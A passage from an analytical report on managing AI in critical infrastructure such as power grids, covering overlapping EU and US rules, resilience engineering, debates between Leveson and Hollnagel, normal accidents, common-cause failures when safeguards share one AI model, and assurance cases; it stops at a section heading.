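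A common scale makes it easier to decide where to spend money, but it can hide interactions between risks. The March update does no harm when two operators are on duty, because they connect the reactor in four minutes, and a single operator has enough time with the old version. The blackout happens only when a single operator is working with the update. A risk register that lists the update and the one-person shift separately could show an expected loss of almost nothing for each, and for the total. Executives would see the danger only if someone had already analysed the two together and entered the combination as its own risk.

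### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Design | Organisation | People | Binding? | Must anyone check the three against each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance (CISA) | Fallback; limits on active control by AI | Clear roles, vendor contracts, audits | Manual skills, AI training | No | No, though it recommends joint reviews |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Robustness, logs, means of oversight | Risk management, supplier agreements | Competent overseers with authority | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure uses | Partly: the provider considers expected users, not the actual shift |
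| NIS2 | Cybersecurity and continuity measures | Board approval, supplier security | Training for staff and directors | Yes, through national law | No |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Physical protection, means of recovery | Risk assessment, resilience plan | Training and exercises | Yes, through national law | Partly: one plan covers all three, but need not examine AI |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | Fail-safe operation, graceful degradation | Requirements for suppliers | Alerts to human supervisors | No | Undecided |
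| NIST's draft on combined risk | Technical risks on a common scale | One view for executives | Staffing decisions based on risk | No | Partly: it compares risks but may miss interactions |

All six cover each strand in some way, so together they support the weak version of integration, but none clearly requires the moderate version. A utility could comply with every binding rule in the table without putting the two-minute delay and the six-minute response in the same document.

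### Whether overlapping rules are the problem

Companies often complain that overlapping rules break up work that belongs together. A grid company using an AI adviser built on a general-purpose model could deal with five authorities, directly or through its suppliers. The EU's AI Office supervises the model, a national authority supervises the AI system, and others handle cybersecurity, resilience and electricity. The route for reporting an incident can depend on its cause, since NIS2 covers cyberattacks and the resilience directive covers most other disruption. When an incident begins, however, operators may not know whether a frozen voltage reading comes from an attacker or a broken sensor.

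Some of the work is duplicated. If five authorities each want 200 hours of documentation on the adviser and 60 percent of the content is the same, writing the shared part once would cut the total from 1,000 hours to 520. Lawmakers accept at least part of the complaint about duplication. The 2026 amendments let the Commission switch off AI Act requirements where certain product laws already give equal protection. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports, in a package that would amend the resilience directive too (Osborne Clarke, 2025).

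A single regulator for everything would be a poor remedy, though. An electricity regulator knows why 435 kilovolts is dangerous, while an AI authority is more likely to know how retraining can change a model's behaviour. A single body would have to employ both kinds of expert and could still keep them in separate departments. Its mistakes could also affect the whole system, with no second regulator that might notice them. Merging regulators would not necessarily speed up decisions either. The change to Spain's voltage rules was waiting for a regulator's approval before the 2025 blackout, and the delay had little to do with AI law.

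The amendments tend to favour specialist oversight. They keep infrastructure systems outside the AI Office's exclusive control, even where one company makes both the model and the system. They also move most regulation of AI in machinery into the existing machinery law, which must include matching AI safety requirements by August 2028. Manufacturers will then deal mainly with a law they know, and the AI requirements should still apply. A similar approach could work for power and water if sector regulators had enough AI expertise to assess the material submitted to them.

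Removing duplicate paperwork would not close the gap between the two numbers in the March example, but an electricity regulator could do so with a fairly narrow rule. Before accepting an update that could change the timing or content of safety-related advice, a utility would have to test the new version with the smallest shift of staff that might use it, and the vendor would have to supply the information needed for the test. The rule would delay some harmless updates, and small utilities would probably have to share a simulator. It would leave the specialised regulators in place and make the utility's board accountable for a measured result.

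## Adaptive capacity and how resilience engineers build it

Testing an update with the smallest night shift shows whether that shift can handle the events chosen for the test. A real storm may bring down lines, cut the data link that carries the AI's forecasts and block the road to the main substation, all at the same time. The crew then need adaptive capacity, the ability to change how they work when events go beyond what anyone planned for. Resilience engineers study where this ability comes from and how organisations build or lose it. They accept the need for alarms, limits and backups, but argue that planned safeguards always leave some situations uncovered and that organisations have to prepare people for those too.

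### A control room near its limit

In 2018 Woods published a theory of graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch to meet surprises. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory's two assumptions as finite resources and ongoing change. The theory applies to units of any size, from one person to a whole network. Every unit has limited capacity. Woods calls the unused part its capacity for manoeuvre, and a unit with none left is saturated.

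Suppose two operators are on duty in a grid control room during a storm, so together they have 120 minutes of working time each hour. Routine work takes 30 of those minutes, checking the AI's forecasts takes 5, and each line fault takes 10. At 10 pm the operators lose the AI forecasts and have to forecast by hand, which takes 35 minutes an hour.

| Hour starting | Line faults | Work with AI forecasts | Work without them |
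|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pm | 3 | 65 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 10 pm | 5 | 85 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 11 pm | 8 | 115 minutes | 145 minutes |
| Midnight | 12 | 155 minutes | 185 minutes |

Between ten and eleven the crew still finish everything on time, but with 5 minutes to spare instead of 35. A supervisor who looks only for unfinished work sees no problem until the crew start to fall behind at eleven.

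A third operator lives 90 minutes away. If the crew call at ten, help arrives at 11:30, when about 12 minutes of work has piled up, and the three of them clear it before midnight. If they wait until eleven, when they are obviously overloaded, the third operator arrives at 12:30, when almost an hour of work has piled up. Woods uses the term decompensation for this kind of breakdown, in which people respond too slowly to keep up with growing problems. City fire commanders guard against it by keeping crews in reserve and asking for more before they are sure they need them.

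After midnight the work takes 185 minutes an hour, slightly more than the 180 that three people have. A neighbouring control room could cut it to about 155 by sending its own forecasts, unless it buys them from the same supplier and has lost them too. In Woods's theory, no unit can manage the risk of saturation alone, and its neighbours can extend its capacity or shrink it. Head office, for example, would shrink it by demanding a written update every 15 minutes.

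Groups that get in each other's way like this are working at cross-purposes, Woods's second kind of breakdown. People can also get stuck in an outdated approach, for example by planning from the last AI forecast after the storm has changed course.

The theory also separates performance on ordinary days from performance near the limit, because improving one can harm the other. In this control room, the AI saves 30 minutes of work an hour. This gives the crew more room for surprises while the AI is working, as long as managers leave the staffing alone. If they use the saving to cut the desk to one operator, that person has 60 minutes of working time each hour and is overloaded from nine, before the forecasts fail.

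### A test on a failed train

Moerman and colleagues compared the theory with the history of the Fyra V250, a Dutch and Belgian high-speed train that entered service in December 2012 after years of delay. The railways withdrew every train on 17 January 2013, after continuing breakdowns and after one train lost a base plate because of ice. They had cancelled the existing Benelux service when the new one started and had no working fallback. Moerman and colleagues also found that the fixed-price contract for finished trains had limited the railways' ability to monitor design and testing, and so to spot problems early.

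Moerman and colleagues found 21 of the 24 patterns that the theory predicts. This is limited support, because they studied a single project already known to have failed, and one researcher coded all the documents. They also counted one pattern as a match although they describe it in their own notes as traditional risk management, not the kind the theory proposes. One of the three patterns they did not find was capacity for manoeuvre itself. Nobody on the project had used the idea, and Moerman and colleagues say that it cannot yet be measured. The case illustrates the theory well but gives little reason to prefer the theory to a simpler explanation, such as poor planning.

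### Four potentials, and work as people actually do it

Hollnagel divides resilient performance into four potentials: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. In the storm, the crew respond by calling the third operator and monitor by keeping track of their spare time. Afterwards they learn from how the night went. Anticipating means asking, months before the storm, what else might fail along with the forecasts.

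Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is a questionnaire built on these potentials. An organisation writes its own questions for each one, such as how quickly it can bring in a third operator, and staff rate the answers on a scale. They plot the ratings on a star-shaped chart and repeat the exercise later to see what has changed. Because the questions differ between organisations, the charts are of little use for comparing them.

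An average score would also be misleading. The control room might deserve 5 out of 5 for responding, because the third operator always comes, and 1 for monitoring, because nobody tracks spare time. Its average of 3 would look acceptable even though the call would still go out an hour late.

Ratings also depend on who gives them, because managers and operators often picture the work differently. Resilience engineers distinguish work-as-imagined, the job described in procedures and design documents, from work-as-done, which is what people actually do. For example, a procedure may tell operators who lose the AI to use a forecasting spreadsheet. In practice they might take last Tuesday's demand curve, adjust it for temperature and ring the largest factory in the area. If an engineer then removes old demand curves from the screen because no procedure mentions them, operators lose the fallback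 they actually use, even though the written procedure hasn't changed.

### Practising for surprises

Woods (2018) argues that adaptive capacity has to exist before anyone needs it. Most ways of building it involve practice, and each depends on engineers, managers and staff.

| Practice | From technical design | From management | From staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills with the AI off | A quick way to remove the AI and restore it | Paid time, and tolerance for a less efficient afternoon | Forecasting by hand |
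| Manual operation | Valves and switches that people can reach and move | Enough qualified people for several days | Practice at the actual sites |
| Fault injection | Faults that engineers can contain and reverse | A named person who can stop the exercise | Reports of what confused them |
| Spare staff and local authority | A display of workload and reserves | On-call pay and written permission to act | Willingness to call early |
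| Reviews of what went right | Records of what the screens showed | Protection for people who give honest accounts | Openness about shortcuts |

A company could hold its first AI-off drill on a mild weekday afternoon. The AI keeps running where only the instructor can see it, so the instructor can compare its forecasts with the crew's and restore the crew's access at once if a real fault occurs. The instructor records forecast errors and how much spare time the crew have left. Later drills can take place at night, without warning or with one operator missing, because a crew that has practised only on quiet afternoons with full staffing may still be unable to manage in a storm.

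Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how people and equipment cope. Woods describes large digital services whose staff do this even during important periods of operation, because they expect surprises however well they plan. A grid company must be more careful because a mistake could cut power to a hospital. On a quiet day, it could disconnect a backup data link or the AI's forecasts in the live control room, where the crew can see that something is missing. False readings and planted errors in AI advice should be tested in a simulator.

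Giving crews local authority costs less than employing spare staff, but managers may find it harder to do. In the storm, the crew could have standing permission to call in the third operator whenever they have less than 30 minutes an hour to spare, so they would call at ten without waking a manager. The same written rule could let them disconnect a set amount of demand in an emergency, a decision FirstEnergy's operators had never rehearsed in 2003.

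Reviews usually follow accidents, but reviewing a storm that caused no blackout can be just as informative. The reviewers might find that the crew called at ten only because one operator had been caught unprepared the year before. The company could then require the early call instead of depending on that operator being on duty.

### How long people could run the plant by hand

The most direct recent evidence on manual operation comes from a 2026 survey of 696 industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. Only 15 percent said their sites could run by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent did not know (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) contrasts this confidence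 with engineers' doubts.

The two groups' answers may be compatible, since an executive could expect an attack to leave most of the automation working. Security specialists may also know less than operators about manual work. Seven vendors, several of which sell industrial monitoring tools, sponsored the survey. Even so, it is a bad sign that 40 percent did not know, because security staff would probably have heard how it went if their site had recently rehearsed manual operation.

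Forty-eight hours is a sensible threshold for assessing a site's capacity for manual operation. In the previous year's survey, SANS found that organisations contained 60 percent of incidents within 48 hours, while 19 percent took more than a month. Only some incidents force a site into manual operation, but a site that can operate manually for two days is prepared mainly for the shorter ones.

Sustaining manual operation for a month instead of two days is largely a matter of having more staff. Suppose a water utility needs five people in the field at all times to work its pumps and valves by hand. Ten people on 12-hour shifts can do this for two days. Over a month, each would work 84 hours a week, so the utility would need about 20 people to keep to 42. A half-day exercise would show that staff can turn the valves, but not whether the utility has the ten extra people it would need for a month.

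American policy has begun to assume longer disruptions. CISA's CI Fortify initiative, as cabreza describes it in *The Difference Between Incident & Catastrophe*, asks operators to assume in their planning that attackers are already inside critical infrastructure and that outside connections may be unreliable during a conflict. Operators who use an AI model in a supplier's cloud depend on such a connection. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls for making operational resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security.

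Survey evidence suggests that exercises help, but does not prove it. In the survey for *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, just 14 percent of respondents felt fully prepared for emerging threats (Christopher, 2025). Those whose exercises included frontline technicians were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. But respondents rated their own readiness, and well-run organisations may be more likely both to invite technicians and to be ready. Christopher also reports that sites under mandatory rules had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. If the rules caused that difference, they did so by limiting damage rather than keeping attackers out.

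Exercises within one company can also miss shared dependencies. SANS describes a tabletop exercise in which about 200 participants from 70 organisations talked through a long simulated crisis without touching equipment. The scenario involved simultaneous attacks on several sectors. An exercise on this scale could reveal, for instance, that three utilities and a hospital all plan to hire the same emergency generators.

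### What anyone can measure

Adaptive capacity is hard to measure because it concerns events that have not happened and that nobody has described, so researchers tend to measure something easier. Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures*, report a lack of standard measures for infrastructure that uses AI. They collected indicators from earlier publications and ranked them with the help of 12 experts. The highest-ranked indicators were the probability of a risk, energy self-sufficiency, loss of function, recovery time and the lowest level of performance after a disturbance.

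These figures are useful, but most describe robustness or rebound. The ranking criteria were practical ones, such as cost, ease of calculation, availability of data and whether the calculation could be automated. An indicator could score well on all of these without predicting how a crew would cope with a surprise.

Researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation listed 18 capacities of technical systems, such as buffering and early detection, and 23 of people, including patience, a sense of humour and the ability to adapt to change. They related the two lists through four processes: sensing, anticipating, adapting and learning. They concluded that human and technical capacities are interdependent, and criticised earlier research for treating them separately. But they worked from concepts in the literature and did not measure real utilities, so an operator cannot use the result to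 decide whether to buy a spare pump or fund a week of training.

To address the measurement problem, Woods proposes measuring how close a unit is to saturation, whatever is causing the load. An operator can already do a simple version of this in a simulator, where the instructor adds line faults until the crew fall behind, first with the AI and then without it. The crew in the storm example would reach their limit at about eight faults an hour with the AI and five without. If the figure without the AI dropped to four over a year of using it, the company would have an early sign of lost skill. It would still know little about how the crew would handle a completely different kind of trouble.

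### What spare capacity costs

Managers have good reason to question capacity that goes unused on most days. Suppose the grid company pays an off-duty operator €100 a night to stay within reach, or €36,500 a year. Filling a third seat around the clock would take about five full-time people, or €400,000 a year at €80,000 each. If either arrangement prevented one €2 million outage every 20 years, it would save an average of €100,000 a year. The on-call operator would therefore be worth the expense, but the third seat would cost four times as much as it saved.

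The weak point in this calculation is the guess of one outage every 20 years, because nobody can estimate how often unimagined events will happen. A utility cannot pay for every kind of spare capacity that might help one day. It makes more sense to start with whatever would help in many different emergencies, such as cross-trained staff, working radios, an up-to-date telephone list and permission to act, most of which are also cheap.

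### Leveson's dispute with Hollnagel

Hollnagel presents resilience engineering as a shift from Safety-I to Safety-II. Under Safety-I, organisations try to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, mostly react to accidents, and regard people as a hazard. Under Safety-II, they try to ensure that as many things as possible go right, and regard people as a source of flexibility.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, rejects this history, saying that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later version of the argument, Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026), points out that engineers routinely analyse hazards before any accident and keep people in automated systems because people can deal with the unexpected. Leveson also finds "things that go right" too vague to guide anyone, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting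 the river. Other critics agree that resilience engineers claim too much. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, extends the criticism to related movements such as Safety Differently.

Leveson's most practical objection is that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. If a crew skip a check on 40 nights and nothing happens, they may decide the check is unnecessary. But even if skipping it causes an accident on one night in 100, they would still have a 67 percent chance of 40 nights without an accident (0.99⁴⁰).

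Hollnagel's defenders can reply that Safety-I and Safety-II were never meant to compete. A Flight Safety Foundation review notes that Hollnagel credits Safety-I with huge reductions in risk and does not accuse it of holding back progress. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, uses the more neutral terms "centralized control" and "guided adaptability" for two ways of managing safety. Woods's theory also avoids the vagueness problem, because it is about saturation and does not depend on counting what goes right.

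Leveson is persuasive about the history, since hazard analysis is not a reaction to accidents, but her case against learning from success goes too far. Reviewing the stormy night would be worthwhile even though the lights stayed on, as long as the reviewers asked how close the crew came to saturation and did not treat the good outcome as proof of a good method. Leveson herself wants organisations to check during normal operation whether their safety assumptions still hold, and that would involve much of the same work.

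A deeper disagreement remains over how far to rely on people. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), Leveson thinks that depending on human adaptation is dangerous and means the designers have not done their job, whereas resilience engineers think it is unavoidable because every design is incomplete. Both can be right, because no design covers everything, and a manager who trusts the crew to cope may use that as a reason not to buy a second data link.

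As with human oversight, Leveson argues, people can adapt successfully only if the design alerts them to trouble, gives them accurate information in time and lets them intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, highly trained operators lost both information and control when the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The control room in the storm could fail in the same way on a smaller scale. If its weather data arrives over the same link as the AI's forecasts, losing that link would leave a third operator without the data needed to make a forecast.

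## Integration against independence: the argument and its premises

By comparing notes, a network engineer and a shift supervisor could discover in ten minutes that a control room's weather data and AI forecasts share one link, but they may never have a reason to meet. Supporters of integration argue from cases like this. Their argument has three premises:

1. Technical architecture, governance and human factors interact in ways that matter for serious failures.
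2. People who manage each strand separately miss those interactions.
3. A joint approach catches enough of them to be worth its cost.

The argument depends on all three premises together. Suppose serious failures cost a utility and its customers an average of €2 million a year, and 60 percent of that loss comes from failures that depend on interactions. If separate teams would miss half of those failures, measured by cost, and a joint approach would catch 40 percent of what they miss, it would save €240,000 a year, enough to justify spending €150,000 on it. If it caught only 20 percent, it would save €120,000, which is less than it cost. These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones.

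Even if all three premises hold, they only give people a reason to look for interactions together. They don't establish the strong version of integration, in which one owner decides on the design, the rules and the staffing. That version also requires that separate departments would fail to act on what they found. Spain's delay in changing its voltage rules is some evidence for this, although it arose between a company and its regulator, which no company could have put under one owner.

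### Whether the strands interact

The Lockheed L-1011 airliner had three engines so that it could keep flying if one failed. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backup systems in aviation, describes a case in which more than one failed. The same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the rings that prevent leaks. An engineer who studied only the engines would not have seen this connection between them, which a rule sending different mechanics to different engines would have removed.

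Sharma and Pursiainen similarly claim that the most consequential weaknesses of AI in infrastructure come less from outright malfunction than from how people and technology interact, especially when designers have not allowed for surprises. This is plausible, but they do not count failures of each kind.

A sceptic can reply that one department could often have solved the problem alone. The maintenance department could have put the rings on a checklist, just as FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees. Finding faults in several strands after an accident does not show that their interaction was decisive.

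So interactions sometimes matter, but we cannot safely say how often. This is enough to support the weak version of integration, which requires only that a company neglect none of the strands, because three good engines did not make up for poor maintenance. A stronger version depends on whether competent departments, each doing its own job, would have missed the problem.

### Whether separate teams would miss the interactions

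The best argument for separate management comes from Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes nearly decomposable systems, in which the links within each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not negligible.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within each room mostly disappear in hours, while those between rooms last for days. Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every hour and those between rooms halve every 100 hours. After six hours, less than 2 percent of the difference within a room remains, compared with 96 percent of the difference between rooms.

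The rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles can be written as a matrix, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small value ε. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that such a system's short-run and long-run behaviour can be studied separately. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to study the long run.

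Simon thought departmental boundaries worked much like the walls. If so, the people who train a control-room crew don't need to understand the engineers' software, and the engineers don't need to attend the training. The trainers can report, for example, that operators take six minutes to connect a reactor. A few agreed figures like this form an interface between departments, which takes much less work than a joint process.

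One difficulty is that an aggregate can hide the case that matters. If nine shifts in ten respond in five minutes and the tenth takes fifteen, the average is six minutes. An engineer who receives only the average may set a six-minute deadline, which the tenth shift will miss by nine minutes. To prevent this, the trainers would have to know that the engineers needed the slowest time, and they might learn this only by discussing how the engineers planned to use the figure.

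Links that are usually weak can also become strong in an emergency. FirstEnergy's IT staff and grid operators could probably ignore each other's work on most days, but not on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. In an introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls Simon's assumption a little optimistic, because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the same problem.

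Slow changes are also hard to see from inside one department. Woods, in *How to Design a Safety organization*, argues that when organisations split information across internal boundaries and reduce cross-checks between diverse teams, decision makers cannot recognise a drift towards danger as the evidence builds. This supports sharing information, but also keeping the teams diverse, since people who think alike are poor at checking one another.

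Engineers can deliberately make a system more nearly decomposable. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) attribute the safety of air traffic control to this kind of design. Controllers work in separate sectors, with limited and controlled handovers between them, and aircraft stay far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. An AI component that took data from every sector and advised every controller could weaken the separation between sectors, even if its advice was usually better than the controllers' own judgment.

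Separate teams can therefore manage the interactions they know about, if someone has chosen the right figures for them to exchange. Choosing those figures requires a joint study at the start and another whenever a new model or a staffing cut changes the interactions. This supports a fairly undemanding form of the moderate version, in which departments share the analysis but do most of their daily work separately.

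### Normal accidents and high reliability

A joint study is worth paying for only if it can find enough of the dangerous interactions. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to doubt that it can. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) argues that two features of a system make a major accident more likely over time, whatever people do to improve safety. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene.

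Power grids are tightly coupled in this sense. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in frequency measurements in Albany, New York.

Perrow also argued that precautions can make matters worse by adding complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an example. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

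An example from Downer shows how a backup can do net harm. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With four engines, a complete loss of power is extremely rare, but more engines can explode. The chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far lower probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

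Other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that did dangerous work and had few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the managers of a power grid. They called these high-reliability organisations. In their account, such organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, let people with the relevant knowledge make decisions in a crisis, and use a lot of redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Scott Sagan defending these researchers against the charge that they naively expect people to be perfectly rational.

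Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since few organisations had more reason to prevent an accident. Sagan found a long series of near misses, some of which began with false signals from safety devices and backup systems. He sided mostly with Perrow. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same history could be evidence of either the military's luck or the effectiveness of its defences.

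They find serious faults in both theories. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as highly complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow rated much lower, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow also admitted that the ratings might partly reflect how often each industry had accidents, which would make the theory circular. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations because of their good records, so they could not show that the practices they observed had produced those records.

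Some of those organisations also had an easier problem than a utility does, because their staff knew almost everything about the technical side of their work and their methods changed slowly. A grid company that receives a retrained model every month has neither advantage. Even within air traffic control, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and practice.

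Leveson and colleagues' most useful correction is that coupling depends on how a particular system is designed and is not fixed by its industry. Analysts who find a dangerous link can therefore sometimes cut it without adding another safeguard, which removes Perrow's reason for expecting joint analysis to fail. Perrow's warning still applies to a joint approach that adds new links.

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, because the aircraft can almost always fly round again safely. Aborting is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Likewise, letting an operator withdraw an AI component is safe only if the shift has a working fallback.

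### Sharing an analysis, a component or a command

"Integration" can mean sharing any of three things, and they affect coupling very differently.

| What people share | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Engineers, managers and trainers use one record of response times and deadlines | An error in the record misleads all of them |
| Components | The controller, its monitor and the operator's screen use one AI model | One wrong estimate defeats all three |
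| Command | One executive decides on the design, rules and staffing | An executive under pressure relaxes several safeguards at once |

Sharing an analysis adds the least coupling, because the record does not operate any equipment and people have time to correct it. It still adds some, so someone who did not help write the record should occasionally check it against what happens in the control room.

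Shared components are much more dangerous, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in every 100 occasions when someone needs them. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 occasions. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both. Let p be the chance that one safeguard fails and β the share of failures with a common cause. The chance that both fail is then

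P = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

or about once in 925. A tenth of the failures has made the pair almost eleven times less reliable. Adding a third safeguard with the same common cause would barely help, since all three would still fail together about once in 1,000 occasions. Independent safeguards would do so once in a million.

Engineers have often overestimated independence. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash and lost all four engines. Downer reports that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer shut down in 1996 when its software produced a number too large to handle, and the identical backup did the same.

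An AI model can create this kind of dependence without anyone noticing. Suppose a model estimates the voltage at every substation. An automatic controller uses the estimate to choose what to switch, a monitor uses it to reject dangerous commands, and an operator sees it on the screen before approving commands. If these three safeguards each made a dangerous mistake once in 100 difficult situations, independently of one another, all three would fail together once in a million. But if half of each safeguard's mistakes come from a wrong estimate by the shared model, all three fail together about once in 200.

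If the monitor had its own voltage measurements, its failures would be independent of the model's, and the figure would fall to about once in 20,000. Separating this one safeguard would be a hundredfold improvement and would cost far less than reorganising the company. Someone would still have to trace where all three get their information, which requires a shared analysis, so in this case integrating the analysis would lead the company to separate the components.

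Buying a second model from another supplier would help less than it appears to. Downer notes that in experiments, safeguards with different designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than truly independent ones would be. Different designers tend to share ideas about what counts as normal. Two voltage models trained on the same ten years of grid data could both be wrong about a kind of voltage rise that had never happened.

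The same problem extends beyond one company. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI investment as concentrated in a handful of companies. If neighbouring utilities bought the same model, a bad update could affect all of them at once, when each might need the others' help.

### Keeping the checkers separate

Safety engineers keep protective devices separate because of common causes like these. They also keep auditors and regulators separate, but more because of incentives. A control room manager has budgets and deadlines to meet, and people who answer to that manager may find it hard to report that meeting those targets is unsafe. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station, even though its managers said safety came first.

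A single owner of design, rules and staffing would face the same pressure with fewer people able to resist it. An owner who wants to save on electricity and also controls the safety team's budget can raise a tank's trigger level, cut the night shift and postpone the audit. Each of these changes might look reasonable, and no separate department would have to agree to them.

Separate checkers can fail as well. Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, on guards at nuclear sites, warns that adding guards could reduce security in three ways. The new guards may share a weakness with the old ones, everyone may work less hard because others are also on watch, or managers may take more risks because they feel protected. The second effect can be large. Suppose one inspector catches 90 percent of faults. Two equally careful and independent inspectors would catch 99 percent. If each relaxes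 because of the other and catches only 65 percent, together they catch about 88 percent, fewer than one careful inspector would catch alone.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) found support for two of these three effects, including shared weaknesses, in a computer simulation reported in *How a System Backfires*. Bunn sensibly replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that managers should plan the number of guards carefully. More guards might still help substantially.

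An independent checker also needs independent information. An auditor who has a separate reporting line but reads only the company's summaries will repeat any mistake in them. The auditor should be free to read the shared analysis, but also time a night shift in person and take some readings directly from the meters.

Losing this independence could easily cancel the benefit of a joint approach. The utility in the earlier example gained €90,000 a year by spending €150,000 to prevent €240,000 of losses. If it also merged its safety team into operations, and this raised the remaining €1.76 million of losses by 6 percent, it would lose about €106,000 more a year, leaving it about €16,000 worse off than before either change.

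### Diluted responsibility

Critics also worry that if everyone is responsible for the whole system, nobody will feel responsible for any part of it. Leveson and colleagues describe how this can happen when several people control one process and each thinks another is taking the necessary action. They cite the psychologist Jacques Leplat's view that accidents are most likely where areas of control overlap or share a boundary.

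Supporters of a single owner can use the same evidence, since one owner leaves fewer boundaries at the top. But that owner cannot personally connect a reactor or time an exercise, and will have to divide the work again. A company can avoid much of the confusion by naming one person to keep each assumption true. The training manager, for instance, could be solely responsible for the six-minute response time that many others use, and would have to tell the engineers if it rose to seven minutes.

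### What anyone has compared

No study appears to have compared utilities that manage the three strands jointly with similar utilities that manage them separately. The coal-face studies compared ways of organising work, and the trials of STPA compared methods of analysis. Both give some reason to expect joint management to help, but neither tested a whole company's approach to AI.

Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, from Congress to the engineering teams. In the simulation, trying to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, mainly because it led to more rework, and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. This is a good example of an interaction that surprised managers, but the result depends on the model's assumptions.

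The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme suggests, by contrast, that a narrow safeguard with a clear purpose can work very well. It deals only with preventing submarines from flooding and helping them to recover if they do. By 2009 it had run for 45 years without losing a submarine to hull failure. Leveson and colleagues caution, however, that the Navy has no competitors and a strict chain of command, so the programme might do less well elsewhere.

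Counting accidents would settle the question slowly. Suppose 50 utilities adopted a joint approach and 50 similar ones did not, and that a utility without it had one serious failure every 20 years on average. If the joint approach prevented a third of failures, the adopters would have about 17 failures after a decade and the others about 25. If it had no effect, a gap of eight or more would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Supporters could also explain away any failure among the adopters by saying that the utility had not really integrated, much as Perrow's ratings could follow the accident record.

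A simulator study would be quicker, and its results would be harder to dismiss. Researchers could plant 20 dangerous interactions in the design, rules and staffing of a simulated control room, such as an alarm that shares a sensor with the AI or updates that arrive faster than the smallest shift can handle. Some teams would work separately and exchange a fixed set of figures, while others would analyse the room together for the same total hours. If the separate teams found 14 interactions and the joint teams 15, the joint approach would hardly be worth the trouble. If they found 6 and 15, working separately would be hard to justify. The study would not cover interactions the researchers had not thought of, but it would replace two of the invented percentages with measured ones.

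## The assurance case: what an integrated approach requires in practice

Engineers, managers and trainers can share an analysis while keeping their own jobs and reporting lines, but they need somewhere to record what each relies on the others to do. They can use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The best-known kind is the safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry adopted in 1965 in response to a reactor fire at Windscale. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets it.

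### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

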